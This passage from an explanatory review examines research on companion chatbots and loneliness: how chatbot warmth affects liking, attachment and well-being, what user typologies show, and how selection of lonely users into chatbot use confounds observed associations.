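| Wanting: sadness when conversations ended, from 0 to 100 | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Wanting: intention to seek AI company in future, from 0 to 100 | 5.8 points higher at the end | Researchers adjusted for intentions at the start |
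| Benefit: emotional health | No difference (interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD) | Researchers adjusted for health at the start |
| Benefit: social health | 0.04 SD higher, not significant (−0.02 to 0.10 SD) | Researchers adjusted for health at the start |

Liking a chatbot, wanting to keep talking to it and benefiting from it followed different patterns. Over the weeks, people found the warmer versions less engaging but became sadder about conversations ending, and they finished no healthier than people with a colder chatbot. The warmer versions improved mood slightly more after each conversation, but this advantage also faded. The health result is stronger evidence than an ordinary non-significant result because its narrow intervals rule out all but very small differences.

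Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it could not show that doing so has no effect. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation during the month, but people were not randomly assigned to this group or the trial. People who discussed policy every weekday ended the month in slightly better emotional health than this group, but those who discussed personal matters did not. Within the trial, where topics were assigned at random, discussing personal matters led to emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than discussing policy.

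At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time and earned them nothing. About 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). The weekly question therefore seems to measure something that affects what people do.

People can also say goodbye just to be polite. The odds of saying it were about half as high after a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% still did so. How often people said goodbye did not clearly differ between warmer and colder versions, partly because users of the coldest one did so unusually often. About 16% of those users felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Researchers who use goodbyes as a sign of attachment should also ask people why they said goodbye.

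People liked the moderately warm versions of the chatbot most and became most attached to them, while the warmest versions put some people off. A study that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would underestimate how much a chatbot's manner affects liking and attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because 25% of people would show the pattern by chance if both trends were random and equally likely to go up or down. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. If they also discussed personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

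### Groups that an average can hide

Average effects close to zero can mean that chatbots do little for anyone, or that they help some people and harm others. Two studies tried to find such groups by sorting users by their answers.

Sahandi and Banks divided the 467 people from Banks's first sample into five groups. In the table, Connective Coordination is the part of Banks's scale about bonding and being together, and relatedness is the feeling that the AI relationship provides closeness and care. All scores run from 1 to 7.

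| Group in Sahandi and Banks | Share of users | Connective Coordination | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.57 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.87 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.28 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Relatedness rises steadily down the table, but loneliness goes up and down. The most bonded users were the least lonely, as one would expect if companionship with a chatbot worked like companionship with a friend. But there were only about 30 of them, and the intimate-casual users were no less lonely than the disengaged ones. Only three of the ten possible comparisons of loneliness were significant.

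Relatedness may track companionship so closely because the relatedness questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's sense of connection. The loneliness questions did not mention AI. Someone who enjoys a chatbot can truthfully say it makes them feel cared for while still feeling left out by other people.

The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. Some statistical criteria favoured six, but Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups. They describe the five as points along a continuum. Researchers should therefore treat the groups as a summary of how scores vary, not as five distinct kinds of user.

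Liu and colleagues sorted their 404 respondents into seven groups. Two groups scored high for problematic use, such as difficulty controlling how much they used the chatbot, but differed sharply in loneliness. The "fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) were 0.24 standard deviations less lonely than average, with longer sessions and adequate social lives. The "lonely moderate users" (14%) were 0.68 standard deviations lonelier than average and saw less of other people. Averaging the two groups would make problematic use appear only modestly linked to loneliness.

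However, loneliness was one of the characteristics Liu and colleagues wanted the groups to reflect, so it is not surprising that the groups differ in it. The boundaries are also blurred. Researchers often check them with a silhouette score, which compares a person's average distance from their own group (*a*) with their average distance from the nearest other group (*b*):

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

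A score near 1 means that people clearly belong in the groups the analysis assigned them to. The average here was −0.04, so a typical respondent was about as close to another group as to their own. The typology is useful for forming hypotheses about who might benefit, but it can't reliably classify a new user. To test the typology, a researcher would have to define the groups in advance, randomly assign people from each group to use a chatbot or not, and check whether the effects differ between groups.

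### Whether lonely people choose chatbots

Chatbot users could be lonelier than other people because chatbots make them lonely or because lonely people seek chatbots out. A simple comparison combines the two:

observed gap = gap before use + effect of use

Suppose people who start using a companion app are already 0.5 standard deviations lonelier than other people, and the app reduces their loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers who then surveyed both groups would find the users 0.3 standard deviations lonelier and might wrongly conclude that the app had made them lonelier.

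There is good evidence that some of this selection takes place. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, people with fewer close ties were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, by about three percentage points per standard deviation. This implies that companionship users had networks about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than those of other users. At the rate in the benchmark table, this would lower their well-being by about 0.14 points before the chatbot had any effect. Unmeasured differences, such as depression or a recent bereavement, could add to this.

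Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. The answer depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Both processes may occur, but PsyPost notes that Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

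Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit, covering the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. After that first mention, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Comparing people with their own earlier posts removes stable differences, such as a lifelong tendency to be lonely, but not the effect of a recent crisis. In interviews for the same study, users often said they had turned to AI companions during grief or after a breakup. Those losses could themselves have caused the change in their posts.

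Selection can also make chatbots look beneficial. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.175 points lower on a short loneliness scale than those who did not (interval 0.891 to 1.459), and the gap was largest among people with weak social networks. Older people who try a new technology for company may already be more outgoing or resourceful than those who don't, and adjusting for health and digital circumstances may not remove that difference. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier.

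The Guangzhou result doesn't directly contradict the one from Character.AI. Chen, Yang and Chang compared companionship users with people who did not use AI for company, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared them with people who used the same site for other purposes. The samples also differ greatly in age and culture, so neither the positive nor the negative result should be taken as the general effect of chatbot companionship.

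Randomized trials are the best protection against selection. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This would be expected if struggling people use chatbots more, although heavy use could also be harmful in a way that the assigned conditions did not affect.

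Participants in trials may never have wanted a chatbot, which is the other selection problem noted earlier. A study could avoid both problems by recruiting people who are about to sign up for a companion app, then giving a random half access immediately and the rest after three months. Everyone would rate their companionship with a friend at the start, and those with access would rate the chatbot after a few weeks. The researcher could then compare how well the two scores predict later loneliness. The difference in loneliness between the two groups would show whether access to the app had changed it.
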